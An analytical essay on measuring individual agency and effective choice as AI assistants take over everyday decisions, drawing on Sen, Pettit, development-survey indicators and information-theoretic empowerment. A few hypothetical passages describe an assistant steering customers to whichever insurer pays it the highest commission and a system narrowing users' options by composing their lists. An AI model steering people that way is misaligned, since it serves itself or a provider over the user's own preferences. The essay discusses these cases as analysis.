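# Measuring individual agency and effective choice as everyday decisions pass to AI systems

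## What a measure of individual influence has to detect

Individual agency is a person's ability to pursue the goals they value and to affect what happens as a result. Several fields measure parts of it. Development economists use household surveys to ask who decides about money and schooling, psychologists use rating scales and timing experiments, and political scientists ask people whether they think government responds to them. Most of these instruments are older than the AI systems that now draft people's letters, compile the lists they pick a film or a flat from, and make bookings and payments for them. It is not yet clear which instruments would detect a change if people stopped directing their own affairs.

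### Losing influence by small steps

Much of the concern comes from an argument about whole societies. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system trying to seize power. In their view, these systems serve people, however imperfectly, partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but more because the systems have so far needed people. Firms need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people take them up. In the United States, payments for labour have stayed at around 60% of national output for over a century. If machines come to do the work more cheaply, the need for people falls away, and so does the pressure on institutions to look after them. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live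 on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and so have less reason to respond to them.

Every step in this process has an ordinary motive. A company that keeps humans in each decision falls behind a competitor that does not, and governments face the same pressure from rival governments. When people lose influence in one area, they then lose it in others, because economic power brings political and cultural influence. The milder version of the outcome is harder to notice, because the human share in decisions shrinks while people stay prosperous, public services improve and output grows.

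This argument rests on history and incentives, not on data showing the process under way. Some readers accept the dynamics but doubt the outcome. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's posting of *Gradual Disempowerment* thought it more likely for power to end up with a few humans, or with plainly misaligned AI systems, than for everyone to lose it. Expert opinion does not settle the matter either. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks, including loss of human agency and autonomy. The panel put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years above 5% for every risk. But the scale defines catastrophe for society as a whole (for instance, more than a million deaths or the worldwide collapse of democracy), so the ratings do not measure how many people have lost control of their own lives.

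Measures of institutions have the same gap. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of national output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation, among other things. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, write that no widely accepted metrics exist for the erosion of human decision-making, and they model collective agency. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) scores human influence from 0 to 1 but acknowledges that the score leaves open how influence is distributed among people. The LessWrong commenter's objection depends on that distribution. If power concentrates, some people gain influence while others lose it, and the average can stay flat, so only a measure taken person by person would show the change.

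A person can also gain influence while society loses it, or the reverse. A programmer who hands all her coding to an AI system may finish projects she could never have finished alone, and so gain personally. But the economy then needs human programmers a little less, which is the mechanism Kulveit and colleagues describe. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) describes another route, in which personal decisions made with AI advice accumulate into social norms and the training data of later systems, so choices that suit each person can make everyone more alike. Conversely, a democracy could remain sound while some of its citizens lose the ability to handle their own money. Measures of individual influence therefore cannot confirm or refute the argument about societies, but they measure something related that matters to the people concerned whatever happens to civilisation.

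### Effective choice

For individuals, the most usable starting point comes from work on international development. Alsop and Heinsohn (2005), in *Measuring Empowerment in Practice*, a World Bank working paper, call a person empowered if they can turn their choices into the actions and outcomes they want. Their scheme draws on the economist Amartya Sen's idea of agency freedom, a person's freedom to bring about whatever goals they value. They use "agency" more narrowly, for the ability to envisage options and choose among them, and pair it with "opportunity structure", the laws, regulations and customs within which a person acts. One of their examples is an Indian farmer who wanted a bank loan for an irrigation system. His plan was sound, but he could not read, and the bank required 20 completed forms, all his land as collateral and a lawyer to confirm his title.

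Alsop and Heinsohn then distinguish three degrees: whether a choice exists, whether the person uses it, and whether it achieves the result they wanted. For someone who wants to change their family doctor, the choice exists if another practice within reach accepts new patients. The person uses it if they pick a practice instead of staying put or leaving the matter to a relative. They achieve the result if they become a patient of the doctor they picked. A choice is effective if it meets all three conditions. An AI assistant can affect any of them. It might show only two of nine practices, register the person with the nearest one by default, or fill in the form incorrectly.

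The three degrees cover little of how a decision began or what came after it. To include both, it is better to divide a decision into five stages: raising the question, listing the options, choosing, carrying out the choice, and reviewing the result. When a person changes doctors, for example, someone has to notice that the current doctor is unsatisfactory, and someone has to judge six months later whether the new one is any better. A person who does only the choosing can appear fully in charge in a survey about who made the decision.

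Delegation means letting someone or something else decide or act on one's behalf, at one stage or at all five. People have always delegated to accountants, spouses and travel agents, and doing so does not in itself imply a loss. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the same point about societies, which routinely delegate while keeping ways to change the objectives and the rules. Erosion is a lasting fall in a person's ability to settle matters by their own judgement, including the ability to take back decisions they have handed over. The two can look identical at the time of the handover, and the difference appears when the person tries to take the decision back, which most people seldom do.

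### Five people

Five invented people, all of them heavy users of AI systems, mark out the cases that a measure has to sort.

Ana lets an assistant manage her electricity, telephone and insurance contracts. She set the rules, reads its monthly report and sometimes overrules the assistant. Last year she disliked a renewal and went back to managing the insurance herself.

Ben has a similar assistant, which asks for his approval at every step. He approves everything within a second or two without opening the text.

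Carla makes all her own choices about what to watch, what to cook and which jobs to apply for, but she picks from lists that an AI system composes and no longer knows where else to look.

Dev's assistant plans his spending and his dealings with the authorities. The results are good, and he is content with them. When the service failed for two weeks, he could not work out which bills were due or what he could afford. Five years earlier, he had done all this without help.

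Elif has trouble reading the language of the country she lives in, and for years she signed what her relatives put in front of her. She now uses an AI system that translates and explains official letters. With its help, she compares clinics, and she has applied for a course and contested a wrong bill.

A good measure should register a loss for Ben, Carla and Dev and none for Ana and Elif. Set out by stage, the cases look like this:

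| | Raises the question | Lists the options | Chooses | Carries out | Reviews | Could take it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | System | System | System, under her rules | System | Ana | Yes, and has done so |
| Ben | System | System | Ben, without reading | System | Nobody | Untested |
| Carla | Carla | System | Carla | Carla | Carla | Doubtful |
| Dev | System | System | System | System | Dev, by how satisfied he is | No |
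| Elif | Elif | System and Elif | Elif | Elif, with help | Elif | She had nothing to hand over |

None of the stage columns separates Ana and Elif from the other three. Ana has given up the choosing that Carla still does. The last column comes closest, but ordinary surveys and usage logs contain the least information about it.

### Indicators and validity

Nobody can observe agency directly, so it has to be measured through observable indicators, such as an answer to a survey question, a count of reversed decisions or a score on a task. An indicator is valid if it changes when agency changes and stays the same when only something else changes. An invalid one can miss a loss of agency, as when Dev's reading stays high, or falsely show one, as when Ana's reading drops because she has handed over some chores. An indicator can have either fault and still be reliable, meaning that it gives the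 same result when the measurement is repeated.

Researchers on women's empowerment have faced these problems for decades. According to Richardson's *Measuring Women's Empowerment* (2018), the main sources of poor measurement include indicators chosen without enough theory and statistical methods that can give imprecise or biased results. Alsop and Heinsohn separate direct indicators, which record the three degrees of choice, from intermediary ones such as schooling, savings or the laws in force. Intermediary indicators are much easier to find, but they would work badly for Dev, whose schooling and savings are the same as they were five years ago.

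Even a careful indicator can fall well short of measuring its target, as the largest study of AI conversations on this subject shows. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Transcripts seldom show what a user values or did afterwards, so the study mainly records the *potential* for such a loss. It found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations and signs that users had acted against their values in 0.018%. Sharma and colleagues think the true figure for the latter is probably higher, because people who regret following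 advice may never return to the chat to mention it. Their classifier came within one severity level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale, and agreement about a transcript cannot establish that the user lost anything.

Self-reports and behavioural measures go wrong in different ways. A self-report is what people state about themselves. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 participants used a general-purpose AI agent and, after each task, rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting and how much they wanted to check the result by hand. Ben could sincerely answer 5 to both and still approve messages without reading them. A behavioural measure records what people do. For example, a researcher could mix a few requests that Ben ought to refuse into the ones he is asked to approve, and count how many he lets through.

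People's behaviour does not show which goals they value or whether they mind an AI system making a decision for them, so behaviour alone cannot distinguish a loss from a convenience. What people report or approve of is also an uncertain guide. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential.

### Figures on AI use

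The most plentiful data measure only how much people and organisations use AI. The website *Tracking AI Influence*, for example, collects indicators of AI's growing influence on economic, cultural and social life to monitor gradual disempowerment. In January 2026 a short LessWrong post, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, objected that many such proposals don't separate uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. If everyone had AI write all of their code, the post argues, that would not necessarily disempower them in an important sense, and many would be glad to have the work done. The five people all use AI heavily, so counting hours or tasks would give Elif and Dev similar scores.

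The post suggests keeping adoption figures but reading them alongside interviews and other studies of the people who use AI in a given way. It lists other signs of disempowerment: people report it themselves, become less able to predict what a system will do, or rubber-stamp its decisions, which testers can detect by planting errors. It also considers formal measures of power, which roughly count the outcomes an agent could bring about, but warns that someone holding a remote control for the universe with unlabelled buttons has not gained much. A reply to the post points out that planted errors catch the failures testers expect but miss the overseer who sees a problem and keeps quiet for fear of liability, or who responds too late.

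Kulveit and colleagues themselves list how to distinguish helpful augmentation from harmful displacement of human influence as an open research question. Adoption figures still have some value for their argument, which depends on how much institutions need human work and hardly at all on whether each worker feels in control. The objection weakens adoption figures much more as evidence about individuals.

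### Where the verdicts are open to dispute

Dev's case is the most contestable. Sharma and colleagues hold that losing a skill is not in itself disempowering, and give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They count the loss only if the skill was integral to seeing the world accurately, judging by one's own values or acting on them. Knowing what one can afford seems to meet that condition, unlike navigating by the stars, so the verdict on Dev probably stands, though it would not if he had only forgotten how to read a road map. A deeper disagreement is that their definition concerns outcomes, which are good in Dev's case, whereas erosion concerns an ability.

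*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) puts the choice into a formula. In simplified notation its index is

Dis = V(alone) − E[V(with adviser)]

where V(alone) is the value of what the person could originally have attained with no AI adviser, and E[V(with adviser)] is the expected value of the course they actually follow, with both judged by the person's original goals. A benevolent adviser lowers the index, so a well-served Dev may show no loss. The paper also tracks what a person can still secure by their own choices whatever the adviser tells them, and that quantity can fall while the person's goals stay the same. It is the better description of Dev. The formula does get one thing right that a cruder comparison would miss: it fixes the baseline at the start. Measured against what Dev could manage alone today, the assistant would seem more valuable with every skill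 he lost.

A critic can say that deference is normal, as it is between patients and doctors, and Sharma and colleagues agree that deference alone does not prove harm. The critic can also say that Ben loses nothing if the system decides as he would have done, but Ben has no way of finding out whether it does. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) makes the related point that having the final choice over an AI system's output does not by itself establish control over the action the system carries out. Ben's case would be judged less severely if someone competent, perhaps a regulator, checked the system for him.

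Carla has lost the ability to go outside the list she is given, and a measure should lower her score only if it can detect that loss. Choosing from a list is not itself a loss, since shopkeepers and newspaper editors composed lists long before software did. Ana's good verdict depends on checks that work. She sees what the monthly report contains, but if she missed errors planted in it, she would differ from Ben only in the time she spends. Elif relies on her system as completely as Dev does on his, so a test with the system switched off might give them the same low score. A single measurement would not show that Dev's score had fallen to that level while Elif's had always been there.

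## Agency freedom in the capability approach

On Alsop and Heinsohn's narrow reading of agency, Ana gives up a little agency every time her assistant renews a contract. Sen's own concept leads to a different conclusion, because he counts some results that other people bring about as part of a person's freedom.

Agency freedom is a concept from the capability approach, which Sen first set out in the 1980s. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* explains that the approach assesses a person's situation by the valuable "beings and doings" they can actually achieve, such as good health or loving relationships. Income is a poor measure of this because people differ in what they can do with it. *Freedom of Choice* (Sen 1987) gives the example of two people who own identical bicycles, one of whom is disabled and cannot travel as the other does. Happiness is also a poor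 measure, because the disabled person may have come to terms with staying at home.

### Well-being and agency, achievement and freedom

In his 1984 Dewey Lectures, *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, Sen views persons from two perspectives, well-being and agency, and argues that neither can subsume the other. Well-being concerns how a person's own life goes, while agency concerns whatever goals the person has, including some that do them no good. Alkire (2008), in *Concepts and Measures of Agency*, gives the example of someone who volunteers late into the evening at a homeless shelter and comes home tired and anxious. Volunteering advances this person's agency goals but reduces their well-being.

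Sen also separates what people achieve from their freedom to achieve it. Combining this distinction with the first gives the four-cell grid that Frontline's *Capabilities, freedom and human development* reproduces from his later work. To illustrate all four cells, suppose Ana buys her electricity from a small wind cooperative because she wants it to survive, even though it charges more than its rivals.

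| | Achievement | Freedom to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| **Well-being** | Ana's flat is warm and she can pay her bills | She could have kept it warm with any of several suppliers, at various prices |
| **Agency** | The cooperative has her custom, which costs her money | She could support the cooperative, another cause or none |

Agency freedom is the bottom right-hand cell of the table. The four cells can change independently. If Ana's assistant switched her to the cheapest supplier, she would be slightly better off but would have failed at something she cared about. If every supplier except the cooperative closed, both her achievements would stay the same, but both her freedoms would shrink. Standard consumer theory counts the second change as no loss because it values a set of options only by the best one in it. Sen rejects this approach, and assessing an AI system only by the quality of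 its results would repeat it.

### Effective power and control

A person can have the freedom to achieve something even when someone else does all the choosing and acting. Sen distinguishes control, which a person has when they make the choices and direct the procedure, from effective power, which they have when things go as they would choose. In the lectures, as quoted by Alkire, he describes effective power as "exercised in line with what we would have chosen and because of it".

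Sen uses public health as an example. During the 1940s Sri Lanka greatly expanded its medical services, partly to tackle malaria, and began to distribute free or subsidised food. The death rate fell from 20.6 per thousand in 1940 to 12.6 in 1950. Sen attributes much of the fall to these programmes, though other economists have disputed this, and he describes the result as greater freedom to live long. A villager who wants to avoid malaria, and does so because of a public campaign, lives more nearly as she would choose, even though she has no say over where the campaign's staff go or what they do.

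Pettit (2001), in *Capability and Freedom*, collects other examples of this kind from Sen. The police serve the liberty of someone who does not want to be mugged, even though the police, not that person, exercise the control. An unconscious patient who had objected to a treatment keeps a form of liberty if the doctors respect that objection, even against their own medical judgement.

If this is right, delegating to a reliable AI system can make a person freer. For Ana the argument runs as follows:

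1. A person's agency freedom includes effective power, whoever does the acting.
2. Ana's assistant arranges her contracts as she would choose.
3. It does so because she would choose it, so different wishes would produce different contracts.
4. Without the assistant, fewer of her contracts would suit her, because she has no time to compare all the offers.
5. Using the assistant costs her no effective power in other matters.
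6. So Ana has more agency freedom with the assistant than without it.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the premises also seem to describe Dev. His assistant gets good results, he is content with them, and he says this is how he would want his money handled. Either Dev has gained freedom too, or at least one premise is false of him.

### Whether the assistant answers to Ana

G. A. Cohen objected that the importance Sen gave to freedom implied an "athletic" ideal, in which people flourish only by actively running their own lives. This is nearly the opposite of the worry people have about AI. Pettit replies that Cohen mistook decisive preference for decisive choice. On Pettit's account, a person is free on some matter if their preference settles it, whether or not they do the choosing. If only control counted, an unconscious patient would be no freer when doctors respect her wishes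 than when they ignore them. Few people would accept that, so the premise that effective power counts is fairly secure. But effective power is only part of agency freedom, so control may matter as well. Alkire notes that, under the capability approach, development should also advance "process freedoms", which concern how people reach their outcomes. Ana may therefore gain effective power but lose process freedom, and Sen gives no method for weighing one against the other.

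Pettit insists that people must get what they prefer because they prefer it, and that merely getting it is not enough, even if it happens routinely. For example, an AI assistant might move every customer to the insurer that pays it the highest commission, which happens to be the one Ana likes. Her preference would be satisfied, but it would have had no effect on the outcome. For her preference to be decisive, she would have to get whichever insurer she preferred. Otherwise, Pettit argues, a prisoner could become free simply by coming to prefer prison.

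Ana's assistant plausibly passes, since she set its rules and has overruled it. It is harder to say whether an assistant that worked only from a profile of the typical customer would pass. Sen accepts that groups hold effective power in much of social life, and the malaria campaign serves what nearly everyone wants without consulting any particular villager. This works when people want the same thing. Few customers share Ana's wish to pay extra to keep a wind cooperative running, so a system tuned to the average customer would serve most people but fail her.

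A person can also have control over an assistant they never instruct. Pettit describes "virtual" control, in which a person lets an arrangement run only because it gives them what they want, and would revise it if it stopped doing so. Ana has this kind of control, since she disliked one renewal and took the insurance back. Ben's assistant may be doing what he would want, but he lacks virtual control because he reads nothing and so would not act if the arrangement gradually got worse.

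Dev falls somewhere between them. He would notice an unpaid bill or an empty account, but probably not a savings plan slightly worse than the one he would once have made, because he judges by how satisfied he is.

### Pettit's objection from favour

Pettit adds a condition that Sen had not stated, that a person's capability must not depend on someone else's goodwill. In his example, an oil-rich ruler decides, perhaps on a whim, to spend his income on his poor subjects. He pays for food, excellent teachers, travel by helicopter and treatment in the best foreign hospitals. People may use these things or not. Their prospects are good, and their preferences are decisive whatever they are. Yet, according to Pettit, they lack the *capability* to live well, because everything depends on the continuing goodwill of one man who is under no obligation to them. If the benefits also depended on flattering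 him and his family, the subjects could keep them only by lowering their standing as persons.

This is the republican idea of freedom as non-domination, on which a person is unfree if someone else *could* interfere with their choices arbitrarily, even if that person never does. It bears on the word "reliably" in the argument about Ana. An assistant may do what she would choose every month for ten years, and the company behind it may still be able to raise the price, withdraw the service or begin favouring its partners. On Pettit's account, Ana has been fortunate, but whether she is free depends on whether the company has to answer to her.

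Pettit allows that independence of others' favour comes in degrees, according to how hard it is for them to impose their will. Ana is fairly independent, because she can leave, she has already managed one contract without help, and a company that treated her badly would lose her as a customer. Dev has much less independence. The two-week failure showed how much power the provider had over him, even though nobody was using it. If the company doubled its price, he would have to pay it or go without a budget.

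The objection would be much weaker if Dev could move to an equally good competitor in an afternoon, or if the law obliged providers to keep serving him on fair terms, because he would then depend very little on any one company's favour. A republican might consider him free in a well-regulated market, but he would still be unable to work out what he could afford, so his case would still count as erosion. Competition protects him less than it seems to, however, because someone who cannot judge a budget is badly placed to tell which provider to choose.

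### Sen's replies

Pettit presented his paper as a defence of Sen, but Sen treated it as a serious challenge and answered it in *Reply* (Sen 2001) and again in later work. In *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom*, Qizilbash reports the central example, in which a disabled woman cannot leave her house without help. In the first case, nobody helps her. In the second, volunteers of goodwill always help her, so she goes out whenever she likes. In the third, she has well-paid servants who must obey her. Republicans count her as unfree in both the first and second cases, since the volunteers could stop coming. Sen thinks this misses an important difference, because she can go out in the second case but not in the first. He accepts that dependence matters, but objects to a "single focus" on it.

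To its user, an AI assistant resembles the servant in the example, who has to obey. But most assistants belong to a company, which is closer to the volunteers because users depend on its willingness to supply the assistant on acceptable terms. Before Elif had her translation system, she was like the person without reliable help of her own, and now she can compare clinics and contest a bill. A purely republican measure could record no gain for her, because she depends on a provider instead of her relatives. Missing that gain seems a worse mistake than ignoring the provider's power over her.

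Another reply is to bring dependence inside the capability approach. Qizilbash points out that self-respect is one of the functionings Sen often mentions. If relying on volunteers undermines the woman's self-respect, then her capabilities differ between the case with volunteers and the case with servants, and we can recognise the difference without a separate theory of domination. This reply looks weak for AI systems. People may feel humiliated by having to ask a neighbour or flatter a ruler, but paying a monthly subscription seldom embarrasses anyone, so Dev's self-respect may be intact.

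Sen can also say that all freedom depends on other people. In an address printed in The New York Review of Books, he describes individual freedom as "an integral product of social arrangements". Pettit agrees about the police and democratic government, under which he thinks citizens enjoy a modest collective form of freedom without having to act themselves. His test for such arrangements is whether those who act on people's behalf would be forced to change if they stopped serving people's preferences. So the disagreement over Ana's assistant depends largely on what would happen to the provider if the assistant began to serve her badly, and whether she would know.

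### When the system shapes the preference

Both of Pettit's conditions take a person's preferences as given. He assumes that what someone *would* choose depends on their current dispositions. If an AI system has changed Ana's dispositions, what she gets may perfectly match what she would choose only because of that change.

Carla is the clearest case. She gets whichever film she asks for, and would get a different one if she asked for that instead. She could keep asking even if the list provider disappeared, as long as she knew what to ask for. Her preferences are decisive, but they came from lists that a system composed. In Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, which Qizilbash discusses, Nora can do more or less as she pleases because her husband lets her. At the end she tells him that he arranged everything to suit his own tastes, and that she came to share them or pretended to. A legal right to make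 her own choices would have ended her dependence on his favour, but it would not have made those tastes her own.

Sen has a partial answer. In his account, agency concerns goals that a person values *and has reason to value*, and Alkire quotes him on the need for "careful assessment of aims, allegiances, objectives". So a taste that Carla would lose if she learned how the lists work need not count. But if researchers make this assessment, they replace her judgement with their own, and if Carla makes it, she uses judgement that the system has helped to form.

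Fixing the baseline at the preferences she had before she began using the system avoids this circle, but treats every later change of mind as suspect. Elif's wishes changed too. She had not thought of taking a course or disputing a bill until she could read official letters, so measuring her by her old wishes would hide most of what she has gained. The relevant difference seems to be whether a person could learn of alternatives and reconsider, which cannot be determined from her past or present wishes.

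### What existing indicators capture

Surveys have mostly measured control. Alkire reviews the indicators used in development work and finds that they concentrate on who makes decisions and leave effective power largely unmeasured. Control is easier to measure because people can usually report who chose a child's school, for example. To report effective power, they have to judge what would have happened if they had wanted something else, including what other people would have done.

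Results can sometimes replace that judgement. Sen uses life expectancy, which measures achievement, as a sign of the freedom to live long, because nearly everyone who can live longer does. Sri Lanka, with a national product of 360 dollars per head in 1984, had a life expectancy of 70, while South Africa, with 2,340 dollars, had a life expectancy of only 54. The inference fails where people want different things. A low electricity bill is not evidence of Ana's effective power, because she wants the cooperative more than the saving.

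For individuals, the best-known proposal is a shortlist of four indicators that Solava Ibrahim and Alkire published in 2007 as *Agency and Empowerment*, intended for comparisons between countries. In substance, interviewers ask the following:

| Indicator | Question in brief | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Control over personal decisions | How much control do you feel you have over personal decisions that affect your everyday activities, from none to all? | Felt control |
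| Autonomy in particular areas of life | How far do you act as you do because you have to, to avoid blame, or because you value it? | Motives |
| Household decisions | Who normally decides about this matter? Could you make your own decision if you wanted to? | Control, used and in reserve |
| Changing one's life | What would you most like to change, and who will contribute most to the change? Can people like you change things in your community? | Expected power |

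The general question about control is short and easy to ask in any country. But researchers can't tell what respondents had in mind when they answered, a weakness Alkire also finds in a similar item that asks people to place themselves on a ten-step ladder of power and rights. One respondent may be thinking of a spouse and another of an employer, and a person can have plenty of say in one area and none in another. Ana might answer "most decisions" because she wrote the rules, or "some" because the assistant applies them. Dev has his bills paid and nobody ordering him about, so he could easily answer "most", and the indicator may rank him above Ana.

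Researchers compute the Relative Autonomy Index from questions about motives, which record whether people endorse what they do. Alkire values these questions because they let respondents judge by their own values, but warns that those values may have adapted to circumstances. The questions don't measure power or control, and both Ana and Dev would sincerely say that they use their assistants because they want to.

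Household decision questions measure control most directly, but on the opening question Ana and Dev would both score low for matters they have handed over. Taken alone, that score would wrongly show a loss for Ana. Alkire points out that a record of who decides does not show whether someone who does not decide prefers it that way. It also does not show whether decisions achieve what the person wanted. The follow-up question, which Alsop and Heinsohn recommended in a similar form, addresses the first problem by asking whether the person could decide if they wished. Ana can answer yes and point to her insurance. An accurate answer from Dev would be no, so this is the only item on the shortlist that correctly scores Ana above Dev. But the question records what people believe, and before the failure Dev would probably have answered yes, remembering that he had managed his own money five years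 earlier.

The question about changing one's life comes closest to measuring effective power, since a person can expect a change to happen through others. However, it covers only what people would like to be different, so Dev, who is content, may have nothing to report. Elif might have named her relatives a few years ago as the people who would bring about change and would now name herself, so for her the indicator changes as it should.

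Alkire suggests measuring power more directly by borrowing from the psychologist Albert Bandura, who asks people how certain they are that they can bring about a given result. Bandura also describes "proxy agency", in which people get others with expertise or influence to act for them, sometimes to avoid the work of becoming competent or the stress of being responsible. Ana and Dev would get the same high score on a scale of confidence in one's proxies, which would be correct as a measure of effective power.

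Pettit's conditions suggest three more discriminating questions about any matter a person has handed over: whether it turned out as they wanted, whether it would have turned out differently if they had wanted something else, and whether they could still get what they want if the provider changed its terms. Ana could answer yes to all three. Dev could answer yes to the first and perhaps to the second. He would have to answer no to the third unless a competitor could take over, and even then his answers would not show that he cannot manage alone.

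## Options open to a person and decisions the person makes

It is hard to establish what would have happened if a person had wanted something else. It is easier to count the options open to a person and the decisions the person makes, and both look worth counting. An AI assistant can increase one while reducing the other. For example, an assistant that searches every shop in the country for a washing machine gives its user many more options but may leave them with fewer decisions to make.

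### Three axioms that lead to a count

Welfare economists have tried to rank option sets, meaning the alternatives open to a person at a given moment, by how much freedom of choice they offer. Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proposed three conditions, or axioms, that seem hard to reject:

1. Any two sets with a single option each offer equal freedom, since neither leaves anything to choose.
2. Two different options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
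3. The ranking of two sets does not change when the same new option, previously in neither, joins both.

In symbols, with ≽ for "offers at least as much freedom as", ~ for "offers as much as" and ≻ for "offers more than":

{x} ~ {y}

{x, y} ≻ {x}

A ≽ B if and only if A ∪ {z} ≽ B ∪ {z}

Only one ranking satisfies all three axioms and is also transitive, meaning that if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. Under this ranking, a set with more options offers more freedom, whatever the options are.

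The proof first shows that all sets of the same size offer equal freedom. Suppose one traveller can take only a bus and another only a tram. They have equal freedom. If both can also take a train, they still have equal freedom, so {bus, train} ranks level with {tram, train}. Swapping one option for another therefore never changes the amount of freedom, and a series of swaps can turn any set into any other set of the same size. The proof then shows that one extra option always adds freedom. The set {bus, tram} offers more than {bus}, and adding a train to both, and then a bicycle, preserves the difference.

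Pattanaik and Xu's abstract calls counting a "naive principle". According to van Hees's *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* (2004), they thought the result so implausible that at least one axiom had to go, and they blamed the third. If a train alone offers as much freedom as a blue car alone, that axiom implies that a train and a red car offer no more freedom than a blue car and a red car.

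Sen objected to ranking sets of options without considering what the person prefers. Counting options gives three electricity suppliers that a person would never use the same value as three they like. Van Hees disagrees, arguing that preferences affect how valuable a person's freedom is but not how much of it they have. That distinction may well hold, but individual agency concerns goals that people value, so a measure of it has to take preferences into account somewhere.

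### Attempts to repair the count

Both complaints are relevant to shopping assistants, because long lists tend to contain many near-copies and many things the user would never buy. Pattanaik and Xu later proposed sorting options into groups of similar ones and counting the groups, which would reduce 2,000 washing machines to perhaps a dozen types. But the method records only whether two options differ, not by how much, so a blue train and a red bus offer as much freedom as a blue train and a glass of red wine. Van Hees tried to include degrees of difference by measuring the distance between each option and the set it joins, and found that several natural versions lead to contradictions. If the distance to a set means the distance to its nearest member, four evenly spaced options, such as holidays in Greece of one, two, three or four weeks, are enough to produce a contradiction.

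Other repairs take preferences into account. *Freedom of Opportunity* (Ryan, 2012) describes a rule that counts only "essential" options, those whose removal would make the set worse. This excludes unwanted products, but also perfect substitutes, since a person could lose either of two identical machines without being worse off. The "effective freedom" ranking in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster, 2010) allows for people's uncertainty about what they will want. In this ranking, one set of options offers at least as much freedom as another if its best option is at least as good under all the preferences the person might turn out to have. Variety therefore matters only if the person's tastes may change, since one excellent option is enough for someone with fixed tastes.

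This last idea suits the problem of AI systems best, but it has two drawbacks. It leaves many pairs of sets unranked because different preferences favour different sets, and somebody has to list the preferences a person might have. If Carla's lists have narrowed what she can imagine wanting, a ranking based on her present tastes would show little loss when her options narrowed too.

### Empowerment: how much a person's actions change

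Researchers who build artificial agents arrived at a different measure. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced *empowerment* in 2005 to put a number on how much an agent's actions can affect what happens next. The definition is

empowerment = max I(A; S′)

where A is the action, S′ is the later state of the world, and the maximum runs over all the probabilities with which the agent might pick its actions. I(A; S′) is the mutual information between the two, which is the uncertainty about the later state minus the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the action. The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question.

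If a telephone menu has four keys and each always reaches a different department, the caller can bring about four distinguishable results and has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If two of the keys lead to the same recorded message, three results remain and empowerment falls to log₂ 3, about 1.6 bits. Empowerment is zero if every key leads to the recording or if each key connects to a department at random, because in either case it makes no difference which key the caller presses.

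The maximum in the formula keeps long lists of actions from distorting the result. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) describes an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last to another. If the agent picked all 100 equally often, it would nearly always produce the same result, and the mutual information would be only 0.08 bits. But the agent could use the last action half the time, which gives one full bit. Empowerment therefore counts two possible results, whereas the cardinality rule of Pattanaik and Xu would count 100 options. Adding actions with identical results doesn't raise empowerment, but two results that differ trivially still count as two.

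The original definition of empowerment includes perception as well as influence. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the concept, relates actions to what the agent's own sensors later register, so an effect that the agent could never perceive adds nothing. There is some evidence that people notice how much empowerment they have. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites experiments in which people performing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and did better when empowerment was high. However, a laboratory task has a short list of actions and results, and nobody could draw up such a list for a person's whole day.

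### POWER and the unlabelled remote control

Empowerment takes no account of goals. Alexander Turner, an AI safety researcher, and his co-authors proposed a measure called POWER that does. It is the average, across a very wide range of goals, of how well a perfectly competent agent could do from a given position. Holding cash gives more POWER than holding a cinema ticket of the same price, because cash helps with most goals and the ticket with only one.

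The example of an unlabelled remote control for the universe, from *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, is an objection to both empowerment and POWER. If the remote has 1,000 buttons and each has a different effect, one press carries log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits of empowerment, five times as much as the working telephone menu. POWER would also be enormous, because a perfectly competent agent would know which button to press. But the actual holder doesn't know what the buttons do, so they can't use the remote to get anything they want and might do terrible damage by trying.

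Both measures describe a person's position but leave out what the person knows. *Active Inference* (2026) partly addresses this by distinguishing objective empowerment, calculated from how the world actually works, from subjective empowerment, calculated from what the agent believes about it. An agent with no idea what the buttons do expects the same spread of effects from each one, so its subjective empowerment starts at zero and rises as it explores and learns. Learning by trying out buttons works reasonably well for a telephone menu but poorly for pensions, where a mistake may take years to show.

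Part of Elif's gain was learning that she could contest the wrong bill, which she could already have done before she had the translation system. Dev's case shows why measuring beliefs is not enough. Before the failure, his subjective empowerment was probably high on a matter he no longer controlled. A measure would need to include both subjective empowerment and real control, and the gap between them would often be the most useful part.

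Even when a person's options are clearly labelled, maximising empowerment can give them options unrelated to their goals. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a person has four possible goals and three moves. One version of a robot assistant gives the person a board of seven switches, and the person can flip one or none on each move. This allows 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible sequences, or 9 bits of empowerment, but no switch has any connection with the four goals. With the other version, the switches are frozen and the person can reach any of the goals with certainty, which gives only 3.7 bits. An assistant that tried to maximise empowerment would therefore give the person the working switches.

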